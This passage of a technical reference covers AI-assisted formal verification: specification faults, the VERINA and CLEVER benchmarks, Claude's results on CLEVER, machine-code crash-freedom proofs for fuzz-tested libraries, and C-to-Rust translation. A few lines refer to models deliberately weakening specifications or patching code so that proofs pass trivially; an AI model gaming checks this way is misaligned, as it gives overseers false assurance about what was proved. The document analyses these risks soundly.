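A model can write a proof by trial and error because the verifier rejects every faulty attempt. Lean or Dafny will also report a syntax error in a specification, but they can't detect a missing requirement because they have no record of what the user wanted. If a model writes ten different specifications for a task, all ten may compile, and choosing among them takes judgement. Kleppmann expects this to become the main challenge once proving is automatic. He still counts it as progress because he thinks writing a specification is vastly quicker than writing a proof by hand.

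### Soundness and completeness

A specification is sound if it rejects every wrong program, and complete if it accepts every right one. A program is right if it does what the user wants, so no tool can establish either property without another statement of the user's intent to compare the specification with.

Sorting a list is a good example, because nearly everyone agrees on what it means. A first attempt in Dafny might look like this:

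```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
```

The postcondition requires only that no element of the output is larger than a later one. A method that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because the specification doesn't require the output to have the same elements as the input. That requirement is easy to get slightly wrong. The table shows which outputs five versions of the specification accept for the input [3, 1, 3].

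| Postconditions | Accepted outputs | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | [], [7], [1, 3, 3] and many others | Unsound |
| Ordered, same length as the input | [0, 0, 0], [1, 3, 3] and many others | Unsound |
| Ordered, same set of values as the input | [1, 3], [1, 1, 3], [1, 3, 3] and others | Unsound |
| Ordered, each value as often as in the input | [1, 3, 3] only | None |
| Strictly increasing, each value as often as in the input | None | Incomplete |

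In Dafny, adding the line `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)` fixes the first attempt. A multiset records how often each value occurs but ignores the order. The specification in the last row of the table differs from the correct one only in using `<` instead of `<=`, so no program can meet it for a list with repeated values.

People often notice an incomplete specification because the proof of a correct program fails and someone looks for the reason. An unsound specification makes the proof easier, so no failure prompts anyone to check it. Preconditions work the other way round, because excluding too many inputs makes the proof easier and excluding too few makes it harder.

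Some disagreements reflect users' different needs rather than faults. Suppose the list contains invoices to sort by date. One user may need invoices with the same date to stay in their original order, while another may prefer a faster method that can reorder them. A specification that requires the original order is right for the first user but too strict for the second.

### How researchers score specifications

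The strictest method compares the model's specification with an expert's reference specification that the model has not seen. The model must prove the two equivalent, meaning that every program that meets one also meets the other. The proof covers all programs, but it does not show that the reference itself is correct. A correct specification also fails if the model cannot finish the proof.

Testing a specification takes less effort. Researchers collect correct pairs of inputs and outputs, then alter some to make them wrong. A complete specification accepts the correct pairs, and a sound one rejects the wrong ones. For sorting, [1, 3, 3] is a correct output for [3, 1, 3], while [1, 3] and [3, 1, 3] are wrong. Researchers can also produce wrong outputs by adding a small bug to a correct program and running it. But tests can miss faults in a specification. The version with "same set of values"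 passes if none of the wrong outputs drops or replaces a duplicate.

The third method is for people to read the specification, which can take a lot of work. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes how his company, Succinct, used Claude to formalise in Lean the main theorems from about 30 pages of new cryptographic arguments that nobody outside the company had reviewed. Claude wrote the proofs largely on its own. Most of the human labour went into the theorem statements and definitions, which took dozens of rounds of review. The project took people one to two times as long as writing the paper, whereas such work often requires ten times the effort.

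The mistakes were easy to overlook, and Dalal found most of them only after building a page that showed the English and the Lean side by side. Claude sometimes swapped "for every" and "there exists", which turns "every lock has a key" into "one key opens every lock". It also defined attackers with less information than real ones would have, so the theorem covered only a weaker threat. Dalal saw no sign of cheating, and the errors look unintentional, unlike the deliberate weakening described earlier. He now recommends writing the definitions and statements by hand and leaving only the proofs to the model.

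### VERINA and CLEVER

Two Lean benchmarks from May 2025 test whether models can turn a description into a specification. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025) contains 189 programming tasks. Its scoring program first tries to prove that the model's specification is sound and complete relative to a reference specification. If it can't, it uses tests instead, with a median of 5 correct and 12 incorrect cases per task.

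One task is to remove the element at position `k` from an array. The reference precondition is that `k` is less than the array's size. If a model writes "less than the size minus one", a correct test that removes the last element shows the precondition is too narrow. If it writes "less than the size plus one", a spoiled test with `k` equal to the size shows the precondition is too broad. When a specification passes every test but has no proof, the benchmark gives it the verdict "might hold" and counts it as a success.

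The best model, OpenAI's o3, wrote a sound and complete specification for 52.3% of the tasks in one attempt, correct code for 72.6%, and a valid proof for 4.9%. By these figures, it had moderate trouble with specifications and severe trouble with proofs. The results in the previous section show that the proof figure is now far out of date.

For *CLEVER*, Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote reference specifications in Lean for 161 of the 164 HumanEval exercises. The model reads an exercise's English description, writes its own specification and proves it equivalent to the hidden reference. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. No model or proof tool completed all four steps for more than one problem, and none completed the first two for more than three.

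That first-half score was poor evidence of how good the specifications were. A correct specification counted as a failure unless the model also finished the equivalence proof, and those proofs were longer than the proofs about programs. The score would reflect specification quality only for a model that could prove nearly anything at this level.

### Claude Code on CLEVER

Such a model existed by May 2026. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) describes running Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 on CLEVER, with tools for compiling Lean and searching its libraries, and up to an hour per attempt. The paper reports that Claude wrote an arguably valid specification for 98.8% of the problems, and that CLEVER's equivalence test accepted 81.3%.

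The two percentages have different denominators. The first is 159 of all 161 problems. The second is 65 of the 80 problems for which the researchers found no fault in the benchmark's reference. Their final classification accounts for every problem:

| Outcome for Claude's specifications | Problems |
|---|---|
| At least one proved equivalent to a sound reference | 65 |
| Valid, but based on a different reading of the task from the reference | 13 |
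| Valid, but the reference or a definition it uses is faulty | 81 |
| Only timeouts or faulty specifications | 2 |

Claude wrote valid specifications for 78 of the 80 problems with sound references, and 65 of them passed the equivalence test. The other 13 failed because the problem descriptions were ambiguous. In one exercise, the output could reasonably be either a list in the original order or the same elements in any order. In another, Claude required an exact root of a polynomial, while the reference allowed a close approximation.

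That last case shows why "arguably" matters. The benchmark requires the program to return a fraction, and some of these polynomials, such as x³ + 2, have no root that is a fraction. No program can meet Claude's specification for these polynomials, so the specification is incomplete for that task, yet it counts towards the 98.8%.

The figure also combines three runs. In the first, Claude received only the description, and at least 147 of its 161 specifications were valid. In the second, it also received test cases and guidelines that the researchers had written after studying the references' style. The number of specifications with faults of their own fell from 10 to 2, but the number of differing interpretations rose from 22 to 31. In the third, Claude wrote 290 specifications to cover every reading it could defend of the 105 problems still in dispute. Only 15 matched the reference. It is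 hard to guess which reading someone had in mind, even with several guesses, but a user who was present could explain which one they meant.

### Faults in the references

About half of CLEVER's references were faulty, although people had written them with care. Thakur and colleagues spent an average of 25 minutes writing each one, and a colleague spent another 15 reviewing it. One of the faulty references appears in their paper as an example of good practice. The task is to return true exactly when a list `q` is a palindrome and its sum is at most `w`. In simplified notation, the specification is

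```
(result → palindrome q) ∧
(result → sum q ≤ w) ∧
(¬ palindrome q → ¬ result) ∧
(¬ (sum q ≤ w) → ¬ result)
```

The last two lines only restate the first two in reverse. No line requires the result to be true when both conditions hold, so a program that always returns false meets the specification, much like the linear search that always returned −1. CLEVER includes a finished correctness proof for this problem, but the proof couldn't expose the fault because a correct program also meets the specification.

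Thakur and colleagues had considered a simpler, correct version, in which the result is true if and only if both conditions hold. They rejected it because a model could copy it into the program and make the proof trivial. A specification that differs from the program provides a more independent check, but here it was also easier to get wrong.

Sosso and colleagues found slips in Lean notation, such as missing brackets, in 48 of the 80 faulty references. A common slip was writing "and" instead of "if". One reference requires the divisor to be positive *and* the result to be correct, when it should require a correct result *if* the divisor is positive. No program can meet the first version when the divisor is zero. Other references misstate the task. One specifies decrypting where the description asks for encrypting, and another lets a program drop duplicates, the same mistake as in the sorting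 table.

Claude made the initial diagnoses, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. Most of the diagnoses included a concrete counterexample. The researchers also repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the open model Kimi K2.5. Together, these two models flagged 77 of the 81 faulty problems and raised eight false alarms among the other 80. Most of the false alarms involved references based on an unusual but defensible reading of the task.

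The equivalence test also has a flaw. Any two specifications that no program can meet are equivalent, because both accept the same empty set of programs. Two such proofs from Claude passed the test, and the researchers removed them from the count.

Claude also wrote programs and proved them correct against the reference specifications. It succeeded on 70 of the 80 problems with sound references, or 87.5%. At least one failure was unavoidable, because the specification amounts to the Collatz conjecture.

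Trying to prove a program correct exposed far fewer faults than comparing two specifications did. During the proofs, Claude flagged 44 of the 81 faulty problems. On 34 of the others, it proved a program correct against a specification that misstated the task. A completed proof is least informative about faults that weaken the specification, which do the most harm. Claude completed a proof without flagging the fault on 13 of the 17 problems whose fault appears to weaken the specification, but on only 21 of the other 64.

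These results also affect training, because a reward based on a reference, like the one Yan and colleagues used, would teach a model the reference's faults or penalise it for avoiding them. Having several models write specifications independently and investigating each disagreement looks like a better use of a prover, though it wouldn't catch a misreading that all the models share.

### Finding the rule that a program breaks

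CLEVER and VERINA supply a description of each task. Much existing software has no adequate description, so a model must work out the intended behaviour from the code. In a study of logic bugs, Anthropic separated this step from the reasoning that follows. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* reports that the study's benchmark contained 21 known bugs in four projects: the database SQLite, the image library image-png, and the compression tools zstd and Brotli.

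The model, Claude Mythos 5, received the source code from before the fix. In the blind trials it had to infer the rule the code violated, and in the informed trials the researchers told it the rule. It made three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each. A bug counted as found if any input gave different results in the old and fixed versions.

| Method | Found without the rule | Found with the rule |
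|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 confirmed by the engine |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs. Symbolic execution runs it with unknowns in place of inputs and uses a solver to look for values that would break the rule. In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to show in prose that the code obeys the rule, and a step that doesn't hold points to a possible bug.

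By trying to prove the code correct, the model found all 21 bugs when it was given the rule and 8 when it was not. This suggests that the main difficulty is stating what the code should do, and that reasoning about the code is easier once someone has stated it. Code review found 20 bugs with the rule and 11 without it, and these differences from the proof results are too small to rank the two methods.

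The comparison probably overstates the difficulty of writing specifications, because the researchers gave the model a rule they knew the code broke, which also told it where to look. A developer writing a specification gets no such hint and has to state all the important rules, most of which the code obeys. Giving the model twenty rules per project, with only one broken, would separate the effect of knowing the rules from the effect of knowing where to look.

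No verifier checked the proofs. The scoring tested only whether an input triggered the bug, and the researchers assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning. The results are evidence that models can find bugs by arguing about correctness, but not that the arguments would pass Lean's proof checker. The models may also have remembered some of the bugs. When asked about them without seeing the code, Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten disclosed through 2024, but at most one of the eleven disclosed after that.

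Models are getting better at inferring the rules. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. On the nine bugs that no model recalled, the counts were zero, one and five, so recall alone doesn't explain the improvement.

### Cheaper sources of specifications

Few teams would have the time to write a full specification for a large program from scratch, even at CLEVER's 40 minutes per small function. They can instead start from something that already records part of what the software should do.

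Standards documents come closest to stating intent. A file format or network protocol often has a published description that different groups have implemented independently, so the description doesn't inherit one program's bugs. Someone still has to translate the prose into logic, and the prose can be ambiguous or leave choices to the implementer. Leroy had a similar worry about the formal definition of C. A standard also covers only what implementations must share, which leaves out most of a program's internal behaviour.

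For some standards, the simplest description is the computation itself. Thakur and colleagues left out an exercise on MD5, a function that turns a file into a short fingerprint, partly because its specification would have to describe the exact calculation. A proof against such a specification can still catch coding errors, but a misunderstanding of the standard could easily appear in both the specification and the program.

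In Anthropic's study, 12 of the 21 bugs were in software for PNG, zstd and Brotli, which all have published format descriptions. Giving the model the whole description, instead of just the one rule the bug broke, would be a useful further test of how much a standard helps.

The old program is the most detailed source for a specification, since it determines an output for nearly every input. The specification for a translation can be that the new program behaves like the old one, so nobody has to guess the purpose of each function. But this specification preserves the old program's bugs, and it doesn't define what the new program should do where C leaves behaviour undefined.

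Inferring a more general specification from the code is less reliable. When VERINA gave models the reference program along with the description, the specifications barely improved, and some got worse. The paper suggests that the details of the code distract models from its purpose. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent that reads a Python module's code and documentation, infers properties the module should have, and tests them on generated inputs. When a test fails, either the program or the inferred property is wrong, and someone has to decide which, a step Anthropic describes as laborious. Three experts reviewed each high-priority bug, for an average of an hour per bug, and the team dropped any bug that an expert doubted.

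Existing tests are a third source of specifications, and the one most projects already have. An ordinary test gives the expected output for one input, so a model must guess the general rule from examples. Tests that run on generated inputs already check a general rule, and some fuzz tests can become theorems with little change. A typical test for a compression library checks that compressing a file and then decompressing it gives back the original. Proving this for every file would rule out a class of bugs, but a library that left every file uncompressed would also satisfy the theorem.

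## Proofs about software already in use

A team can also leave old C code in C and prove properties of it. The team keeps software that has worked for years and avoids the bugs that translation can introduce. Microsoft is instead rewriting its cryptographic library SymCrypt in Rust and verifying the Rust code.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest attempt to verify existing code with AI. Working with the verification company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, starting from the libraries' own fuzz tests.

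### From a fuzz test to a theorem

All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes widely used open-source software. A fuzz test is a small program that reads a file of generated bytes and passes them to a library. A simplified one for an image decoder might look like this:

```
int main(void) {
  size_t size = read_input(data);
  Image *img = decode(data, size);
  if (img != NULL) {
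    assert(img->width > 0);
    free_image(img);
  }
  return 0;
}
```

The test has no expected output. It fails only if the program crashes, accesses memory it shouldn't, or reaches an `assert` whose condition is false. The test is easy to generalise because these failure conditions are the same for every input.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the main elements of the method, which fit together as follows.

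1. A compiler turns the fuzz test and the library into one program for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. The program is single-threaded and static, so it contains all the library code it needs and loads none at run time.
2. The test's expected outcome becomes a property of that program. For any input under 64 MB, the program must exit normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.
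3. Claude writes a proof of this property in Rocq.
4. Rocq's kernel checks the proof against the property.

In symbols, with P as the compiled program, the theorem has roughly this form:

for every input b: size(b) < 64 MB → every run of P on b ends in a normal exit

A "run" here is a sequence of steps in a mathematical model of the processor and Linux. The model defines how each instruction changes the processor's registers and memory. As with the linear search, the proof needs an invariant wherever the program jumps back to an earlier instruction, but this invariant describes registers and bytes instead of named variables.

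EconoTimes reports that Anthropic wrote the properties, while the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина reports in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* that Claude did. Who wrote them matters less here than for most specifications, because the properties share one simple pattern that a reviewer can learn once.

### Why the proof is about machine code

A proof about C source code depends on a formal definition of C and on a compiler that preserves the program's meaning, but a proof about the compiled program needs neither. If a compiler bug made the program crash on some input, a theorem that the compiled program never crashes would be false, so it could not have a valid proof. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that one processor model works for programs written in any language, whereas source-level verification needs a separate model for each language.

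Source-level proofs can also miss the support code included in a compiled program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of the compression library zlib that its developers had verified in Lean. The fuzzing exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program uses and the proof did not cover. A proof about every instruction in the compiled file would have had to account for the runtime too.

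However, the theorem covers only one compiled file. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's caveat that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load glibc, the usual C library on Linux, at run time. The verified programs instead contain musl, a smaller C library.

It can matter which compiled program a proof covers, because two compilers may treat the same faulty source differently. Category Labs, which works on the software for the Monad blockchain, gives an example in C++. A loop writes one element past the end of an array and into the array next to it, which is undefined behaviour. GCC, with high optimisation on x86, compiled the code as if this could not happen. The program overwrote the neighbouring value with 0 but still returned the old value, 123. Another compiler could produce a program that returns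 0, as the programmer intended. A proof about that program would be valid but would not apply to the x86 program.

Leip's team, from the security firm Zellic and its partner V12, is trying to close this gap with frontier models and expert guidance. It has proved a security property of a complete x86 program that includes glibc. Such a proof is harder even before the program's own code runs, because a plain C program on x86 with glibc typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions during start-up as it would on RISC-V with musl. A string comparison function used during start-up, for example, takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the heavily optimised x86 version. The team's theorem assumes one specific processor and allows the program to crash during start-up. The program is also single-threaded and statically linked, so the proof does not yet cover loading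 glibc at run time.

### The volume of proof and the bugs it exposed

In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, Smith (2026) puts the output at 180 million lines, or about 750,000 for each of the 239 fuzz tests that Claude proved. That average is nearly four times the length of the original seL4 proof. Keles puts the total at a billion lines and doesn't explain the difference. According to EconoTimes, the work took a few weeks, whereas the seL4 proof took about 20 person-years.

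That comparison makes the new proofs look more impressive than they are, because the seL4 team proved far more than the absence of crashes. Proofs about machine code are also longer than proofs about source code, so the line count depends partly on which kind of code was verified.

Nobody will read 180 million lines, so confidence in the result depends on Rocq's kernel, the model of the machine and the 239 properties. Anthropic has invited others to check the work and is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no code changes, the specifications it could not prove, and previously unreleased parts of the trusted base.

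When a program has a bug that breaks the property, no proof exists, and the failed attempt can lead to the bug. РБК-Украина lists several of the bugs that came to light:

- a counter that could drop below its minimum during decompression and cause a write outside the permitted memory
- a fault in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory
- an out-of-bounds read that depended on the order of operations on open files
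- a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files
- a logic error that let a user bypass a restriction on loading files

The image decoder is the clearest example of proof's advantage over fuzzing, because fuzzers mostly try small inputs that run quickly. The last bug on the list differs from the others because bypassing a restriction doesn't necessarily cause a crash. The model may have noticed it while studying the code for the proof. РБК-Украина reports hundreds of bugs in total, but Anthropic's summary mentions only bugs that had gone undetected for years and gives no count.

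Models can find many bugs without proving anything. Help Net Security reports that in Anthropic's later study of logic bugs, the benchmark runs found 316 bugs besides the 21 that the researchers had built their test around. Developers already knew of or had fixed 189 of them, and a language model, not a person, had judged which findings were real. Unlike a proof, such searches can't show that any kind of bug is absent.

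Claude also patched the bugs it found and then wrote proofs about the patched programs. The guarantee for those libraries therefore applies only to the patched versions. Patching also creates a risk similar to the specification tricks described earlier. An image decoder that rejected every file would satisfy the theorem because it would never crash. The project's ordinary tests would catch that, but a patch that wrongly rejected a few rare files could pass the tests and still satisfy the theorem.

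### What "123 libraries verified" leaves out

These programs have been proved free of crashes, but only under the conditions below. Crash freedom is their level in the ranking of guarantees at the start of this reference.

| Condition of the theorem | Not covered |
|---|---|
| 239 fuzz-test entry points, about two per library | Code that none of these tests reaches |
| The program exits normally | Wrong results |
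| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| One thread | Errors that arise when several threads share data |
| A static RISC-V program | Builds for x86 or ARM, and libraries loaded at run time |
| A modelled Linux and a fixed memory budget | A real system that departs from the model |

The first condition is the easiest to overlook. The example test gives the decoder a whole image at once, but a web browser might give it an image piece by piece as the data arrives, using functions that the test never calls. The proof would not cover those functions, even though they belong to the same library.

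The figures also don't give a success rate, because the 239 entry points are the ones Claude managed to prove. Keles would drop the phrase "formally verified software" and have people name the property they proved and the program they proved it about. He also thinks the trusted base of these proofs is still huge, since it includes models of both the processor and Linux.

The result is valuable within its limits because many of these libraries read untrusted files, and attackers commonly exploit memory errors in such code to take over machines.

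### A proved model and the program that runs

Most of the smaller projects prove properties of a Lean or Rocq model of the software rather than the software itself. A model leaves out detail and is much easier to reason about, but a proof about it applies to the real program only to the extent that the model matches the program.

Category Labs learned this with a safety rule in Monad. To save time, Monad accepts transactions based on account balances that are three blocks old and executes them later. If a user has spent the money in the meantime and can't pay a transaction's fee, the software aborts and the chain halts. Monad therefore reserves 10 units of its currency in each account for fees. The team modelled these rules in Rocq and proved that every accepted transaction can pay its fee. The work exposed a flaw in the design document before anyone had written the code. The rule checked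 only the sender's balance, but a transaction could also drain someone else's account.

The C++ code that implemented the rule still had a bug. Another new feature had changed how the software tracks balances when it runs transactions in parallel, and the code for the rule didn't account for this. One computer on the test network crashed because a transaction could not pay its fee, which the proof had shown to be impossible in the model. The team fixed the bug long before the public launch and later proved the C++ function equivalent to the model. That proof used a framework called BRiCk, which converts C++ source into an almost identical structure in Rocq. The conversion is deliberately simple because the proof assumes it is correct.

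A similar gap exists in FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners that produces cryptographic evidence that a particular language model wrote a reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* describes three versions of the system: the paper, the protocol the team formalised in Lean, and the running code. The team doesn't promise that the three agree, and someone has to check the Lean statements by hand.

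FlashProve includes two programs for checking the evidence. Lean guarantees that one accepts only claims covered by the team's theorem, but it is slow. The other is written in C++ for everyday use. The two agreed on every piece of evidence in the tests, and those tests are the only link between the theorem and the C++ checker. The program that generates the evidence is not formally verified. A bug in it can't make a sound checker accept a false claim, but it could leak data that the protocol is supposed to keep secret.

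Formal models written by AI can differ from the code much more. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites SysMoBench, a benchmark in which language models wrote formal models of real distributed systems. Nearly all the formal models were valid in form, but they scored only about 46% on agreement with the code. When the benchmark team asked Claude to model Etcd, a database that runs across several machines, it returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm that Etcd uses. This model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd itself.

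Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing what AI gets wrong. But they also credit AI-written models as a way to find bugs. They cite the head of Claude Code, who had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of Anthropic's products in Lean and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. An inaccurate model can still reveal bugs that occur in the real program, but a proof about it may be worthless.

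### How much of the work people did

*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes the most automated of these projects, a GitHub workflow in which AI agents study a codebase, write specifications and prove theorems in Lean with "near-zero" human involvement. On three real codebases, the workflow produced over 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone autopilot. The bugs are better evidence than the theorem count, because developers can confirm a bug by running the autopilot. The count doesn't measure how strong each theorem is, and with so little human involvement, the agents largely chose what to prove.

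At Category Labs, people did all the early proof work. The fee proof took them four person-weeks in July 2025. The team would not be surprised if agents could now do more than 95% of that work and cut the time to under one person-week, but nobody has reported repeating the proof with an agent. The team now writes the specifications, and agents do much of the proving, often over several days with little supervision.

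An agent given a false statement may spend days trying to prove it without making progress, yet find a counterexample at once when asked for one. The team now asks for a counterexample first, and for a proof only if the agent doesn't find one. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly failed to find the parallel-execution bug by reviewing the C++ code. When given a formal specification of the function, it first produced a faulty proof sketch, then found the bug when asked for a counterexample. The team already knew about the bug, and that knowledge may have influenced the specification, but it argues that the obvious specification would have excluded the bug anyway.

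Newer models need this help less often. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 missed a different design flaw during an ordinary review and found it only when it attempted a proof. In June, Opus 4.8 found the same flaw by review alone. Category Labs warns that its samples are small and that earlier discussions of the flaw may have entered the newer model's training data.

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* gives the most detailed account of working with an agent, though it covers a 2009 research paper about concurrent programs, not software in use. In 2025, one of the paper's authors had Claude Code formalise it in Lean. He acted as what he calls a project manager, assigning one stage at a time and writing almost no Lean himself. About halfway through the plan, the project had 2,535 lines of Lean, 1,232 of them proofs.

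He thinks the work took longer than it would have by hand. The agent usually needed one or more corrections per task, each after a wait of five to ten minutes. The most damaging errors were rare misunderstandings that Lean could not detect. The agent recorded them in comments and later based further work on those comments. Finding and removing the errors required an expert. He was also less confident in the definitions than he would have been in an expert's, and checking them all would have been arduous. The models have improved a lot since then, but wrong definitions that still compile remain a problem, as Dalal found with Claude's cryptographic definitions.

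The human contribution to the Anthropic study is harder to judge. Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks, but the post lists 15 authors, including several well-known verification researchers. A company without such experts may not get the same result with the same model.

All these accounts come from the people who did the work, and most of them have a commercial reason to present it well. One success shows that something is possible, and when they publish the proof, anyone can re-run the checker without trusting them. But readers cannot tell how many similar attempts failed, because few people write up abandoned projects. Estimates of time saved are weaker still, because none of these projects measured a team working on the same proof without AI. The Galois post cites a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, in which developers believed that AI tools had made them faster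 when measurements showed that they had become slower.

### When the code or the verifier changes

A proof about software in use has to be updated as the software changes. Category Labs verified an early version of the code that executes a block of transactions in parallel. For the proof, it simplified the way the code manages memory, and the proof doesn't account for any change since February 2025, so the theorem doesn't apply to the program now in use. The team is adapting the proof to the current code without the simplifications.

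Proofs can also break when the code stays the same. Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, gives an example from SPARK, a language derived from Ada that has an automatic verifier. Seven years earlier, he had proved code that safely copies data between areas of memory. The code was still correct, but the latest version of the verifier could not finish the proof. New versions search for proofs differently, which makes some proofs easier and others harder. Ochem knew how to fix the problem by adding or adjusting hints, but he expected it to take several days and kept postponing it.

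Ochem gave an AI agent the code, the tools and his original article about the proof. With a few high-level hints from him, the agent restored the proof in about an hour, most of it spent running the verifier. He then asked it to make the proof less demanding, and it reduced the time limit from 600 seconds to 120. Ochem is chief product officer at AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, but he links to the agent's changes, so others can check that it did not change the specifications.

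This task suited an agent unusually well because the code was correct, the specifications existed, and the old hints gave most of the argument. After a change to the code, an agent would also have to work out why the proof failed. The closest evidence on that harder task comes from the libraries Claude patched, where it wrote new proofs for the changed programs.

Even a compiler upgrade counts as a change to those libraries, because it produces different machine code. According to РБК-Украина, Anthropic expects better models and the reuse of existing proofs to reduce the cost considerably. Reuse will have to work well, since almost every new release of the 123 libraries will alter the machine code that the proofs describe.

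## Translating C to Rust: experiments judged by tests

Translating C code into safe Rust makes the whole program memory-safe, and the compiler rechecks this after every change. But the translation may change what the program does. Most researchers look for such changes by running tests, so the success rates below are the shares of programs that passed tests, which doesn't prove the translations correct.

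### Obstacles between C and safe Rust

The C function below copies the positive numbers from one array to another and returns how many it copied. It also keeps a running count of the numbers it dropped.

```
static int dropped = 0;

size_t keep_positive(int *dst, const int *src, size_t n) {
  int *start = dst;
  for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    if (src[i] > 0) *dst++ = src[i];
    else dropped++;
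  }
  return dst - start;
}
```

The expression `*dst++` writes to the address in `dst` and then advances `dst` by one element, without checking that the array has room.

C2Rust, the best-known rule-based translator, converts C into Rust almost line by line. Its output for this function would look roughly like this, with some details simplified:

```
static mut dropped: i32 = 0;

pub unsafe extern "C" fn keep_positive(
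    mut dst: *mut i32, src: *const i32, n: usize,
) -> usize {
    let start = dst;
    let mut i: usize = 0;
    while i < n {
        if *src.add(i) > 0 {
            *dst = *src.add(i);
            dst = dst.add(1);
        } else {
            dropped += 1;
        }
        i += 1;
    }
    dst.offset_from(start) as usize
}
```

`*mut i32` and `*const i32` are raw pointers, which Rust's compiler does not check. The Rust function behaves like the original, including its faults, so if the destination is too small, both write past its end.

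A Rust programmer would more likely write this:

```
pub fn keep_positive(src: &[i32]) -> (Vec<i32>, usize) {
    let kept: Vec<i32> =
        src.iter().copied().filter(|&x| x > 0).collect();
    let dropped = src.len() - kept.len();
    (kept, dropped)
}
```

Here `&[i32]` is a slice, a reference that carries the array's length, and `Vec` is an array that grows as needed, so the function cannot overrun either one. However, the new signature does not fit the old C callers, which can pass the same array as both source and destination to filter it in place. Safe Rust allows a piece of memory to have either several read-only references or one writable reference at a time. If the Rust function took a writable destination and a readable source, the compiler would reject the in-place call. The right translation therefore depends on how the rest of the program uses the function.

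The global counter causes a similar problem. Any function in the C file can read or reset `dropped`, but safe Rust forbids direct access to a changeable global variable because two threads might use it at once. The safe version returns the count for each call, so a caller that needs the running total has to add up the counts.

In C, any function with a pointer to dynamically allocated memory can free it, and only convention determines which one should. In Rust, each value has one owner, and the program frees the value when the owner goes out of scope. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Project-Level C-to-Rust Translation via Pointer Knowledge Graphs* that a C declaration gives only a pointer's type, whereas a Rust declaration also specifies its ownership, whether the code may change the data, and how long the reference lasts. A translator has to infer these three additional properties.

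Sometimes a C declaration does not even show which type of data is stored. A C union stores values of different types in the same memory, and the programmer has to keep track of which type is there. The usual Rust replacement records the type with the value. C also has `void` pointers, which can point to data of any type. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) gives an example from an array library in which a field called `hash_table` is a `void` pointer. Its real type appears only inside a function that uses it, so a translator that reads only the data structure cannot tell which type to give the field in Rust.

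### Transliteration, function-by-function translation and agents

C2Rust gets around most of these obstacles by leaving the code unsafe. Nitin, Lemos do Valle and colleagues (2025) describe its output as almost always correct but lacking the guarantees people usually want from Rust. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) ran it on six interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language. After some manual fixes, four translations passed every supplied test and a fifth passed 184 of 187. The sixth failed all 154 because C2Rust mishandled variable-length structures. The Rust was about 2.5 to 4.5 times as long as the C, and each program declared between 1,199 and 7,701 raw pointers. Experts or a language model then have to clean up this code.

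Language models can also write safe Rust directly. *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline from older models on 2,653 C programs, mostly short solutions to competition problems. The system gives a model the whole program, compiles the answer, and returns compiler errors and failed tests for repair. GPT-4o, released in 2024, translated 54% of the programs correctly at first and 80% after repair. Llama 3, a weaker model, rose from 10% to 22%. Repair fixed nearly all of GPT-4o's compilation errors, but only 43% of the programs fixed this way passed all their tests without further repair.

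Larger projects are harder to fit into one prompt, so many systems translate one function or data structure at a time, starting with those that depend on nothing else. The drawback is that the model must choose a function's signature before it translates the callers. Yuan and colleagues show GPT-4o failing this way on a quadtree, a data structure that divides a map into ever smaller squares. One function passes both the tree and its root node to a helper, and GPT-4o's translation required write access to both. Because the root is part of the tree, the compiler rejected the code. Their system, PtrTrans, first traces pointers through the whole project and finds that the helper needs just one item from the tree, so the translation can pass that item alone.

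Arvinte and Cornelius used Intel's function-by-function system, IDEAS, on a much larger program, the command-line example of the Git library libgit2. The program has about 112,000 lines of C. IDEAS translated about 4,600 functions, data structures and global variables at an average of 55 cents each, or about $2,500 in total. The resulting 116,000 lines of Rust compiled and contained no unsafe blocks.

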